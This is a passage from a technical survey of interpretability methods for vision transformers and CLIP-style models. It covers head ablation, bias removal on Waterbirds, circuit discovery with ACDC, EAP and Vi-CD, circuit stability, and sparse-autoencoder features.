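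To select heads, they started with the rows of the unembedding matrix that correspond to the class names. For each head, they averaged its outputs over the image tokens in each image. They then found the row that best accounted for these averages across all images, fitted it, and repeated the search on what was left, typically for 50 rounds. A head's score is the share of its variance that the chosen rows explain. Unlike SAMI's selection step, this score ignores sign. A head that writes strongly against the correct class name can score as highly as one that writes in favour of it, so reversing the selected heads is less certain to lower accuracy.

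The researchers multiplied the selected heads' outputs by −1 and compared the result with ten random sets of heads. Each set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and shared no heads with it. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what the unmodified model achieved, with the median for the random sets:

| Dataset | 16 selected | 16 random | 32 selected | 32 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
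| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 | 100 | 12 | 99 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25 | 100 | 17 | 102 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 1 | 93 | 3 | 88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 64 | 88 | 42 | 74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 82 | 100 | 46 | 93 |
| DTD (textures) | 94 | 99 | 58 | 96 |

The 32 suppressed heads are about 3% of Mistral 7B's 1,024. The contrast with random heads is very clear on the two datasets of digits. It is weaker on EuroSAT, where suppressing 32 random heads already lowered accuracy by a quarter. Results for the random sets also varied widely on traffic signs, with the middle half ranging from 50% to 95% of normal accuracy. Without the random control, a reader would have attributed all of the loss on these datasets to the selected heads.

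Textures were an exception, as reversing 16 heads hardly changed accuracy. Basile and colleagues suggest that more heads are redundant on this task. If so, the redundancy seems to depend on the model, because reversing 16 heads cut texture accuracy to 23% of normal in Gemma3-12B and 44% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while reversing 16 random heads left it at 94% and 81%. These two models have fewer heads, and reversing larger random sets often did serious damage to their accuracy too. With 32 random heads reversed, Qwen kept 53% of its normal accuracy on textures and 38% on traffic signs.

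Some scores are too low for lost information to explain. LLaVA-NeXT-13B and Qwen both fell to 0% on MNIST with 32 heads reversed, while guessing randomly among the ten digits would score about 10%. The reversed heads may have pushed the models away from the correct digit, as in the "tabby cat" example. The models may also have stopped replying with a digit at all, which would count as wrong because the scoring accepts only an exact match with the class name. Repeating the experiment with the heads set to zero, and counting the replies that were not class names, would help distinguish these explanations.

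Related datasets tended to share heads. MNIST and SVHN shared many, as did EuroSAT and RESISC45. Reversing the heads selected for one dataset also lowered accuracy on related datasets. Reversing those selected for digits even lowered accuracy on traffic signs, many of which have numbers on them. The researchers infer that some heads contribute to number recognition in general.

Part of this overlap may simply come from the class names. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten classes, so the researchers searched for the same ten words in both. The two sets of overhead images share names such as "forest" and "river", and the names of many traffic signs include a speed limit. Since the heads are in the language model, they may help it to produce number words, whatever those words describe. Accuracy fell by similar amounts when the researchers repeated the classification test with keywords that another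 vision-language model had suggested for each image, so the drops do not depend on having the exact list of class names. But the keywords for a picture of a 7 would presumably still include "seven", so the experiment does not separate recognising a number from naming one.

These tests also measured damage to a whole task, whereas SAMI targeted one class at a time. The closest equivalent in *Head Pursuit* is a text-only test that selected heads for country names in Mistral 7B and scored trivia questions about countries separately from the rest. Reversing eight or more heads noticeably lowered the score on country questions, while the score on the other questions fell more slowly. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens lowered both scores equally. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference, since countries make up only about 6% of the answers.

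In image captioning, reversing 16 "colour" heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B cut its use of colour words to 18% of normal, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 91% of normal. Multiplying the outputs of 32 "colour" heads by five raised the use of colour words to 2.4 times normal, with caption quality at 89%. Reversing or amplifying random heads had little effect. Using more colour words doesn't mean the model sees colours better. Amplifying the "quantity" heads added "for ten thousand dollars" to the caption "Two men holding a large check".

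### When switching heads off raises accuracy

The interventions so far have counted as successful when they lowered the classifier's accuracy. Removing a head that carries a misleading cue should raise accuracy, whereas random damage to the model is more likely to lower it.

The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP often misclassifies waterbirds on land because it relies partly on the background. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background is the one where the model is least accurate.

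A small example shows why it matters how the heads are suppressed. Let the number be the score for "waterbird" minus the score for "landbird" on a picture of a waterbird, so that a positive number is a correct answer. Suppose that the background heads contribute zero on average over the dataset:

| Background | Bird heads | Background heads | Normal | Background heads averaged | Background heads reversed |
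|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Land | 2 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 5 |

Replacing the background heads' outputs with their average corrects the classification of a waterbird on land and keeps that of a waterbird on water correct. Reversing the outputs also corrects the first classification but makes the second wrong, because water then counts as evidence for a landbird. A researcher who wants to remove a bias has to replace the outputs with their average or zero.

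Gandelsman and colleagues found the heads to remove by putting their outputs into words. CLIP represents images and texts in the same space, so they could compare each head's outputs with 3,498 short descriptions, most of them general, written by ChatGPT. For each head in the last four layers, an algorithm picked out the descriptions that explained most of the variation in its output. One head's list began with a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, and another's consisted of places such as Arizona and Seoul. The researchers read the lists, labelled the heads by hand, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of all those they had labelled as responding to location. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, five times over, and kept the best result. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was as follows:

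| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five sets) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Later papers usually cite the 25.2-point gain in accuracy from suppressing the location heads in ViT-L/14. Suppressing random heads also gained ten points in that model, and in ViT-B/16 it achieved more than half of the location heads' improvement. These random results are the best of five draws, which makes the control demanding, and the best draw may have included some location heads. Suppressing the location heads still improved accuracy more in all three models, so the heads' labels were informative.

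A gain in accuracy after a head is suppressed does not by itself show that the head carried a misleading cue. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) describes a search that switched off each of a CLIP model's 144 heads in turn and tested the model on matching images with texts, without considering what the heads represent. Removing the most harmful head raised mean recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads raised it further. Showing that a particular cue was responsible requires checking which images improve or comparing the heads with others in the same layers. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) takes the second approach, comparing the suspected heads with ten random sets, each matching the suspected set's number of heads per layer. It presents mean ablation only as a way to confirm that a head carries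 demographic information, not as a remedy for bias.

The approach works on vision transformers other than CLIP. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) rebuilt Waterbirds without background pictures that already contained birds. In each model, it mean-ablated the ten components most associated with location and not with birds. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in every model, and average accuracy also rose.

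Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, replaced the hand labelling with an automatic search. Among pictures whose background did not match the bird, they compared those CLIP got wrong with those it got right. They suspected that heads contributing more on the wrong answers carried the misleading cue, and that heads contributing more on the right answers were likely to carry information about the bird. Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, replaces the first group's outputs with an average (mean ablation), and they found that using zero instead made no difference. The method then strengthens the second group along directions derived from text about how the two kinds of bird differ.

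They also retested the hand-labelled heads, both on Waterbirds and on the hard part of CounterAnimal, a set of photographs covering 45 of ImageNet's classes and sorted by background. The figures are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for CounterAnimal:

| CLIP model | Test | Unmodified | Hand-labelled heads ablated | Locate-Then-Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds | 49.7% | 62.3% | 73.3% |
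| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 44.5% | 61.8% | 74.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | Waterbirds | 50.3% | 58.7% | 71.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | CounterAnimal | 54.8% | 52.6% | 55.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | CounterAnimal | 66.1% | 62.5% | 66.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | CounterAnimal | 72.7% | 71.4% | 73.8% |

Ablating the hand-labelled heads again improved all three models on Waterbirds, though this time the gain in ViT-L/14 was 17.3 points. On CounterAnimal, it made all three worse. One likely reason is that the background helps a model choose among many kinds of animal, and a model that can no longer recognise a habitat loses that help along with the bias. Locate-Then-Correct improved accuracy on CounterAnimal, but only by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Its gains on Waterbirds were larger, but when Yeo and colleagues tested its two steps separately, strengthening the bird heads helped considerably more than ablating the suspect ones.

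Their search also found a distinction that the hand labels had missed. Some heads represent the background itself, while others represent the association between a background and a kind of bird. Ablating the first kind made CLIP much worse at naming the background, but ablating the second kind had a much smaller effect. The second kind is the better target for reducing bias, because the model keeps its knowledge of what land and water look like. The search did not find the same separation for gender, where one set of heads appeared to represent both gender and its association with occupation. Ablation still narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women on generated pictures of people at work. Across the ten occupations where ViT-B/16's gap was largest, the average fell from 74.0 points to 42.2 after ablating the hand-labelled heads, and to 10.0 with Locate-Then-Correct.

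Methods that involve training do better on Waterbirds. Yeo and colleagues combined their method with a small classifier trained on top of CLIP and reached worst-group accuracies of 86.4% to 89.6%, compared with 72.3% to 85.7% for the trained classifier alone. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% for a method that trains the model to ignore backgrounds, even when every waterbird in the labelled training data appears on water and every landbird on land. Training is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants a classifier that works on unusual backgrounds, but ablation shows which heads the model was using to detect the background.

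## Do circuit-discovery methods work on vision transformers?

Switching off attention heads shows which ones a classifier relies on, but not where those heads get their information. A circuit should show both. To find one, researchers determine whether the behaviour they are studying depends on each connection between two components. Researchers working on language models have developed two main ways to automate this, one slow and one fast.

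### Cutting connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a slow method for finding circuits. It works on the graph of attention heads and MLPs, where an edge means one component reads what an earlier one added to the residual stream. As in activation patching, the researcher saves the model's internal values on an original input $x$ and an altered one $\tilde{x}$.

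As the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each edge, it replaces the value that the edge carries with the one from the altered input. If the model's answer hardly changes, the edge stays cut and the search continues on the smaller graph. ACDC usually measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Let $D(C)$ be the divergence between the full model's predictions and those it makes when only the edges in $C$ carry original values. ACDC cuts edge $e$ if

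$$D(C \setminus \{e\}) - D(C) < \tau$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The losses add up. In one of the Pythia models that Makou and colleagues studied, the threshold was about 0.0006, but after ACDC had cut 88% of the 11,467 edges the divergence had reached 0.28.

ACDC recovered most of the circuits researchers had already traced by hand in language models. It is slow because it has to run the model at least once for every edge. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time to extract their circuits, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters.

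The fast way is edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of cutting an edge from a gradient. The gradient gives the rate at which a measure $L$ of the model's performance changes as the input to a component changes. Multiplying it by the change that patching would cause gives a score for the edge from $u$ to $v$:

$$\big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^\top \nabla_v L(x)$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the stream on input $x$. A few passes through the model give scores for all the edges, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared these rough estimates with the results of real patching and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with effects overestimated by a factor of about two.

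EAP can also miss an important edge altogether. Suppose that $L$ rises with a value $z$ until $z = 1$ and then stays flat, and that $z$ is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Patching lowers $L$ from 1 to 0. But the gradient at $z = 3$ is zero, so the edge's score is zero too. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) fixes this with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averaging the gradient over $m$ inputs spaced between the altered one and the original:

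$$\big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(\tilde{x} + \frac{k}{m}(x - \tilde{x})\Big)$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way from 0 to 3 and zero for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of −3 gives the true effect, −1. The calculation takes about $m$ times as long as EAP.

### Removing a zebra from a picture

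All these methods need an altered input, which is easy to make in text. In Makou and colleagues' copying task, the model reads five words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. Replacing the five repeated words removes the clue and leaves the other sixteen words unchanged.

Doing the same to a zebra would mean blanking dozens of patches, and the outline of the hole might be enough to identify the animal. Żukowska and colleagues instead used inpainted pictures from a dataset called ForAug. For each class, they took 128 pictures that the classifier got right, along with the inpainted versions, which lack the object.

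The choice of altered picture partly determines what the circuit contains. Patching traces only what differs between the two pictures, so if both show a grassy background, the search cuts edges that carry information about the grass around a zebra. Żukowska and colleagues intended this, because they wanted circuits for objects and not for typical backgrounds. But the cut edges still carry values from the altered picture, which also contains grass. Background information therefore still contributes when the circuit recognises zebras, and the circuit's accuracy might be lower if the altered picture showed a car park instead.

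If the zebra were replaced with a horse, edges that respond to any hoofed animal would carry similar values in both pictures, and the search would tend to keep only those that tell zebras from horses. The circuits found in language models also depend on how the input is altered. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, added random noise to GPT-2 small's inputs and found that the circuits changed with the amount of noise.

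Żukowska and colleagues looked for the edges through which written words mislead a CLIP model by adding text to ordinary photographs. Both pictures in each pair therefore had the same object and background. Adding text was easier than removing something from a picture, and it required no inpainting.

### From ACDC to Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues call their adaptation of ACDC Vi-CD, for Visual Circuit Discovery. During the search, component $v$ receives the input

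$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \big)$$

where the sum runs over the components that feed $v$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if not. Suppose two heads send an MLP the values 2 and 3 on the zebra picture, and 1 and 0 on the picture without the zebra. The MLP normally receives 5. If only the first head's edge is in the circuit, it receives 2 + 0 = 2.

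Early edges can affect the answer only if components inside the circuit recompute their outputs from the patched inputs. If they sent their saved values from the zebra picture instead, only the edges that lead directly to the class scores would affect the answer.

To save time, Żukowska and colleagues simplified the graph. Normally each attention head has its own edge from every earlier component. Vi-CD gives all the heads in a layer a single shared input but keeps their outputs separate. They estimate that this divides the number of edges by roughly the number of heads, though this holds only for edges into attention. In a ViT with twelve layers of twelve heads, the total number of edges falls from 11,611 to 2,041, a factor of about 5.7.

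The simplification also removes detail. A Vi-CD circuit can show that a head in layer 2 sends information to the attention block in layer 5, but not which of that block's twelve heads uses it, or whether it affects where a head attends or what it copies. Explaining induction requires knowing both, so researchers looking for a particular mechanism would need a more detailed graph.

Vi-CD decides whether to cut an edge by how much the target class's score changes, whereas ACDC usually compares all the predicted probabilities. Żukowska and colleagues then test the finished circuit by its accuracy, so that the search does not optimise the measure used to test the circuit. They set the cut-off separately for each class, at a level where the circuit kept more than 80% of the model's performance. The circuits are reasonably accurate partly because of this choice, so the number of edges they need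 is more informative than their accuracy.

### How small the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open version of CLIP. They list cut-offs for 20 classes, nine of them dog breeds. On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200) recognised the target class almost perfectly. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and increasing its steps from three to ten made little difference. EAP was barely better on ViT-B than cutting edges at random. Results were similar on OpenCLIP, where the other methods' accuracy stayed low until their circuits were much larger. Those methods had the same backgrounds available, so the backgrounds alone can't explain Vi-CD's results.

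The test was also stricter than usual because Vi-CD restores only the connections chosen for the circuit. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if any one of them is in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

The gap between Vi-CD and the gradient methods is probably not entirely due to images, because Makou and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. In their larger models, EAP-IG recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79–99% at the same circuit size. They point out that EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so the edges it keeps may not connect to one another.

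EAP-IG does well on other text tasks. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used it on GPT-2 small with prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1799 to the year", and 4% of the edges were enough for perfect accuracy. EAP relies on gradients, which describe small changes best, and removing an animal from a picture changes many patches at once. This may make images particularly hard for EAP, but nobody has separated this effect from the difficulty of the task.

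Żukowska and colleagues also compared the circuits of different classes using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi were more similar to each other than to those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles. This could mean that the model reuses parts for related objects. But related classes also have similar text vectors in CLIP, so a search that preserves the score for one will tend to preserve the score for the other.

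### Could a circuit pass by always giving the same answer?

Vi-CD's main test uses only pictures of the target class. A circuit that answered "zebra" to everything would get a perfect score.

The search could produce something close to this without any flaw in the code. Imagine a classifier with three groups of edges, which add the following to its scores for "zebra" and "horse":

| | Zebra picture: "zebra" | Zebra picture: "horse" | Horse picture: "zebra" | Horse picture: "horse" |
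|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoofed-animal edges | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stripe edges | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain-coat edges | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Full model | 7 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Circuit for "zebra" | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The full model classifies both the zebra and the horse correctly. The plain-coat edges add nothing on zebra pictures, so a search run only on zebra pictures removes them. The remaining circuit still recognises every zebra, but it also classifies the horse as a zebra. Using KL divergence would not prevent this, because the circuit's scores on zebra pictures are identical to the full model's.

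Results from Anani and colleagues suggest that a circuit can score well on its target class while also giving that class's name to other objects. They looked for circuits in ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, by keeping the channels most relevant to a class and setting the rest to zero. On pictures of the target class, the full network was right 78% of the time and their best circuits 95%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the full network scored 7% and the circuits 94%. They take this as a sign that the circuits leave out misleading cues. But the circuits also scored 98% on ImageNet-O, whose objects belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Any class name is wrong for these objects, so a high score means that the circuit gives them its own class's name anyway.

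Vi-CD should suffer less from this problem. Setting a channel to zero removes everything it contributes, including any constant support for competing classes. Vi-CD's cut edges still carry values from the picture without the object, so the constant support remains. Vi-CD can still lose evidence that appears only in pictures of other classes, like the plain coat in the example.

Żukowska and colleagues come closest to checking for this by merging circuits. They extracted 20 circuits from OpenCLIP for each of the ten classes in Imagenette, a deliberately easy subset of ImageNet. For each pair of classes, they made eight merged circuits, each the union of one circuit from each class. They report that the merged circuits could classify pictures of both classes without further training, so a merged circuit does not give the same answer for every picture.

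This doesn't settle the question for single circuits, as the zebra example shows. A horse circuit would contain the plain-coat edges, because the model needs them to recognize horses. Its union with the zebra circuit would have all three groups of edges and classify both animals correctly, even though the zebra circuit alone misclassifies horses as zebras. Imagenette's classes, such as churches, parachutes and tench, are also much easier to tell apart than zebras and horses.

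Vi-CD's accuracy shows that a small set of edges is enough to recognise an object when it is present, but no one has tested whether the same edges are enough to detect its absence. A direct test would be to run the zebra circuit on pictures of horses and count how often it outputs "zebra". This would take little extra work, because the researchers already have the circuits and a dataset of images from other classes with the objects painted out.

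### Redundancy or noise

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for the same class, each time with a different sample of 128 pictures. The resulting circuits differed, with a Jaccard similarity between 0.6 and 0.8. At that similarity, two circuits of 200 edges share between 150 and about 178 edges. Two sets of 200 edges chosen at random from a graph of 2,041 would share about 20, so the search clearly finds something stable. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs.

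Searches in language models vary at least as much. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the same task and found average similarities of 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model and between 0.39 and 0.59 in the other four. Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts for three standard tasks and got an average of 0.56 with EAP-IG. They tentatively suggest 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Most circuits from both Vi-CD and language models fall short of this. Vi-CD's figures may be higher only because merging made its graph smaller, removing many edges that could have substituted for one another.

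Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as redundancy in the model, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. The variation could instead be noise, if 128 pictures are too few to measure each edge accurately. They found that similarity rose steadily as they increased the sample from 8 pictures to 128, which is what we would expect from noise.

Méloux and colleagues patched each edge in GPT-2 small exactly and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. If edges in a ViT vary as much, an average over 8 pictures will be off by around 18%, and one over 128 pictures by around 4%. An edge whose true effect is within 4% of the cut-off could then easily appear in one circuit but not the next. Each such decision also changes the graph in which the search tests later edges.

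Redundancy and noise can also combine to make circuits vary between runs. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. ACDC will cut the first one it tests, because the other is enough, and then keep the second. If it tests them in the same order each time, redundancy alone will always lead to the same circuit. The circuits differ only if something else, such as a new sample of images, changes the first decision. Méloux and colleagues likewise caution that unstable circuits are consistent with there being several valid ones but do not prove it.

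Removing the unstable parts would help separate these explanations. The circuit should work as well without them if they are noise, but removing all of them should damage it if they are substitutes for one another. Anani and colleagues' method does something like this. They repeat the search on 1,000 random subsets of the pictures and keep only the components that almost always appear, with a threshold of 95% in their vision experiments. They can then prove, with 99.9% confidence, that small changes to the dataset would not alter which components are kept. The guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one picture when there are 50 per class, and can cover 59 such changes when there are 1,000.

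On ViT-B/16, removing the unstable components changed the best accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, and the largest changes were gains. This suggests that the unstable components are noise. However, the components tested were MLP output channels rather than connections between heads and MLPs, and accuracy was again measured only on images of the target class.

In language models, the evidence is more mixed on whether unstable edges are noise. Makou and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about five points when they kept only the edges selected in most of their repeated searches, which also suggests that the other edges were noise. But in the larger models, the shared core that performed almost as well as whole circuits included edges that the search had missed for some word frequencies. Keeping only the edges found under all five conditions recovered from 71% of the circuit's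 accuracy in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. Some edges that a search doesn't always select must therefore be necessary as a group. In both Makou and colleagues' experiments and Vi-CD's, the unstable edges came mainly from attention.

The equivalent experiment for Vi-CD would run only the edges that appear in every search for a class. Żukowska and colleagues identified these core edges and showed that they overlap more between related classes, such as dog breeds. Measuring the accuracy of the core edges alone would show whether the rest of each circuit matters.

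### Paths of neurons

An earlier method for ViTs looks for important neurons instead of connections. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) build a path by selecting one neuron from the MLP in each layer, starting at the first. At each step they add the neuron that most increases a joint score for the whole path. They calculate this score by scaling the selected neurons together from zero to their normal values and accumulating the gradients of the probability of the correct class.

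The score multiplies each neuron's value by the gradients of all the others as well as its own, so it does not measure how much the neurons raise that probability. Its average on one model was 1.009, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. Setting the chosen neurons to zero gives better evidence. In ViT-B/16, a path has 12 neurons out of about 37,000, and removing it lowered accuracy by 2.4%, while removing the most active neuron in each layer had almost no effect. Doubling the values of the path's neurons raised accuracy by 2.0%, but the search uses each picture's correct label, so this is not a way to improve a classifier.

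Related classes used similar neurons, which matches Vi-CD's finding for edges. Wang and colleagues also used 80% of the pictures to find the important neurons for each class. On the other 20%, they protected those neurons and switched off others at random. The model stayed accurate with many other neurons off, and protecting five neurons per layer worked better than protecting more. They conclude that most neurons are redundant. But protecting neurons chosen for a class may also push the model towards that class, as with a circuit that always answers "zebra".

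Unlike Vi-CD, the method leaves out attention, and it doesn't test whether one neuron in a path affects the next. It also picks a neuron from every layer, whether or not that layer matters for the picture. Wang and colleagues chose this rule after scoring neurons one by one in two ViTs with nearly identical designs, both fine-tuned on ImageNet. One had learned from labelled pictures and the other mainly by filling in missing patches. The layers with the largest number of important neurons in one model had the smallest number in the other, so differences in training can change where a ViT's important neurons are.

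## Do sparse autoencoders find the same kind of features in images as in text?

A circuit made of heads and MLPs shows which parts of a model exchange information, but not what that information is about. Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues, for example, found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they soon found many more in language models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because they offered a way around this problem.

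### Why one neuron might respond to several things

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees.

Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, with "dog" as (1, 0), "car" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" as (−0.5, −0.87), so that the directions are 120 degrees apart. A picture with only a car gives the activation (−0.5, 0.87). Its dot product with the "car" direction is 1, and with each of the other two it is −0.5. If the next layer sets negative values to zero, only "car" remains. A picture with a car and a tree gives (−1, 0), which has a dot product of only 0.5 with each of their directions. Overlap between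 directions therefore causes little interference as long as few concepts occur together. But neither coordinate stands for a single concept. The first, for example, is positive for dogs and negative for cars and trees.

An SAE tries to recover the three directions from the activations alone. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a common version:

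$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The SAE turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$, sets the negative ones to zero (ReLU), and rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x}$. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to use few of them at a time. Without the second term, the SAE could rebuild the activation perfectly with features that mix concepts as much as the original neurons do. In the example, a good SAE would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0).

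Researchers can train an SAE on activations from any network because this loss doesn't involve words. The loss also doesn't measure whether the features make sense, so researchers have to check that afterwards. This check is weak by itself, since SAEs trained on language models with random weights can also get good automatic interpretability ratings.

### Labelling features layer by layer

For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at successive layers of three ViTs: one trained on labelled images, one trained as part of CLIP, and DINOv2, a Meta model that learned from images without labels or captions. They used a variant called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest features instead of using a penalty. They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all.

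To test whether the features were easier to understand than neurons, the researchers mixed the two and rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which was which. Sixteen students with no background in the field did the same. Both groups rated the features as clearly more interpretable than the neurons at every layer. Scores were lowest in the middle layers, where some features responded to things like the gap between two objects or a vanishing point.

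The features in the earliest layers looked meaningless until the researchers displayed the patches that activated them most, instead of whole images. Many respond to a colour or a line inside one patch. One detects L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner falls within a single patch. Later layers contain more features for objects and their parts, such as one for the foreheads of various animals.

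These features are better evidence of a progression from edges to objects than Su and colleagues' late "tabby cat" heads, because each layer has its own dictionary, so an early feature doesn't have to point towards a class.

Two families of features have known counterparts elsewhere, the first being curve detectors. The researchers drew synthetic images with a curve in each patch and found features in an early layer that each responded to one angle and together covered all angles. They traced how the ViT builds these features, from colour contrasts to lines to curves, and found steps similar to those Olah and colleagues had described in InceptionV1. DINOv2 and CLIP contained comparable circuits. This extends the evidence for universality beyond convolutional networks. But all these networks learned from photographs, and the shared data may explain the match better than any general property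 of neural networks.

The other family is position detectors, which respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of what the picture shows. Language models have similar features, which respond to a token's position in the text. This similarity is unsurprising, because both kinds of model receive position information as part of their input.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found features in DINOv2 with no obvious counterpart in text. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features and looked at which ones different tasks relied on. The 50 most useful features for marking out objects all followed the objects' edges. DINOv2 had never received any information about depth, but the features useful for judging it fell into three groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse texture.

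Classification often used what Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" features. These are active on the patches around an object but not on the object itself, so anyone who labelled one from its most active patches would probably call it "grass" or "sky". But when the researchers masked out the object, the features became inactive in the background. One interpretation is that they encode "the object is in this picture, but not in this patch".

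### Circuits made of features

The residual replacement model connects features in one layer to features in the next. For each picture, the researchers estimate how strongly a feature $u$ affects the class score $m$ through a later feature $d$:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the feature's median value over the dataset. Suppose "whiskers" is 3 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.5 to "cat's face", and each unit of "cat's face" adds 2 to the score for "tabby cat". The connection then scores 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The search picks the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer before that feed them most strongly, and so on back to the input.

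The circuit for one image of a tabby is much easier to read than a list of attention heads. Its early and middle features respond to fur texture and whiskers. Features for whiskers and an eye then contribute to a feature for a cat's face, which combines with features for stripes and fur to activate a feature for tabby cats.

To measure how much of the class score a circuit preserves, the researchers use the ratio

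$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit. If the full model scores 10, the empty circuit 2 and the chosen circuit 8, the result is 75%. They tested 1,500 ImageNet images and summarised the results over circuits of many sizes:

| Parts in the circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
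| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons, ordinary gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The correction reduces noise that attention and layer normalisation introduce into a ViT's gradients. In the supervised ViT, it improved neuron circuits from barely better than random to 61.4%. Noisy gradients may also partly explain why edge attribution patching did so poorly on ViT-B. If so, a corrected version could be worth trying before giving up on fast methods for images.

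The "neurons" compared with SAE features here appear to be single coordinates of the residual stream. A transformer has little reason to store a concept in one coordinate, because rotating the stream, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would barely change the computation. Rotating the hidden neurons in an MLP would change it, because each neuron passes through its own nonlinearity. The table shows that SAE features make better circuits than stream coordinates, but it doesn't compare them with MLP neurons.

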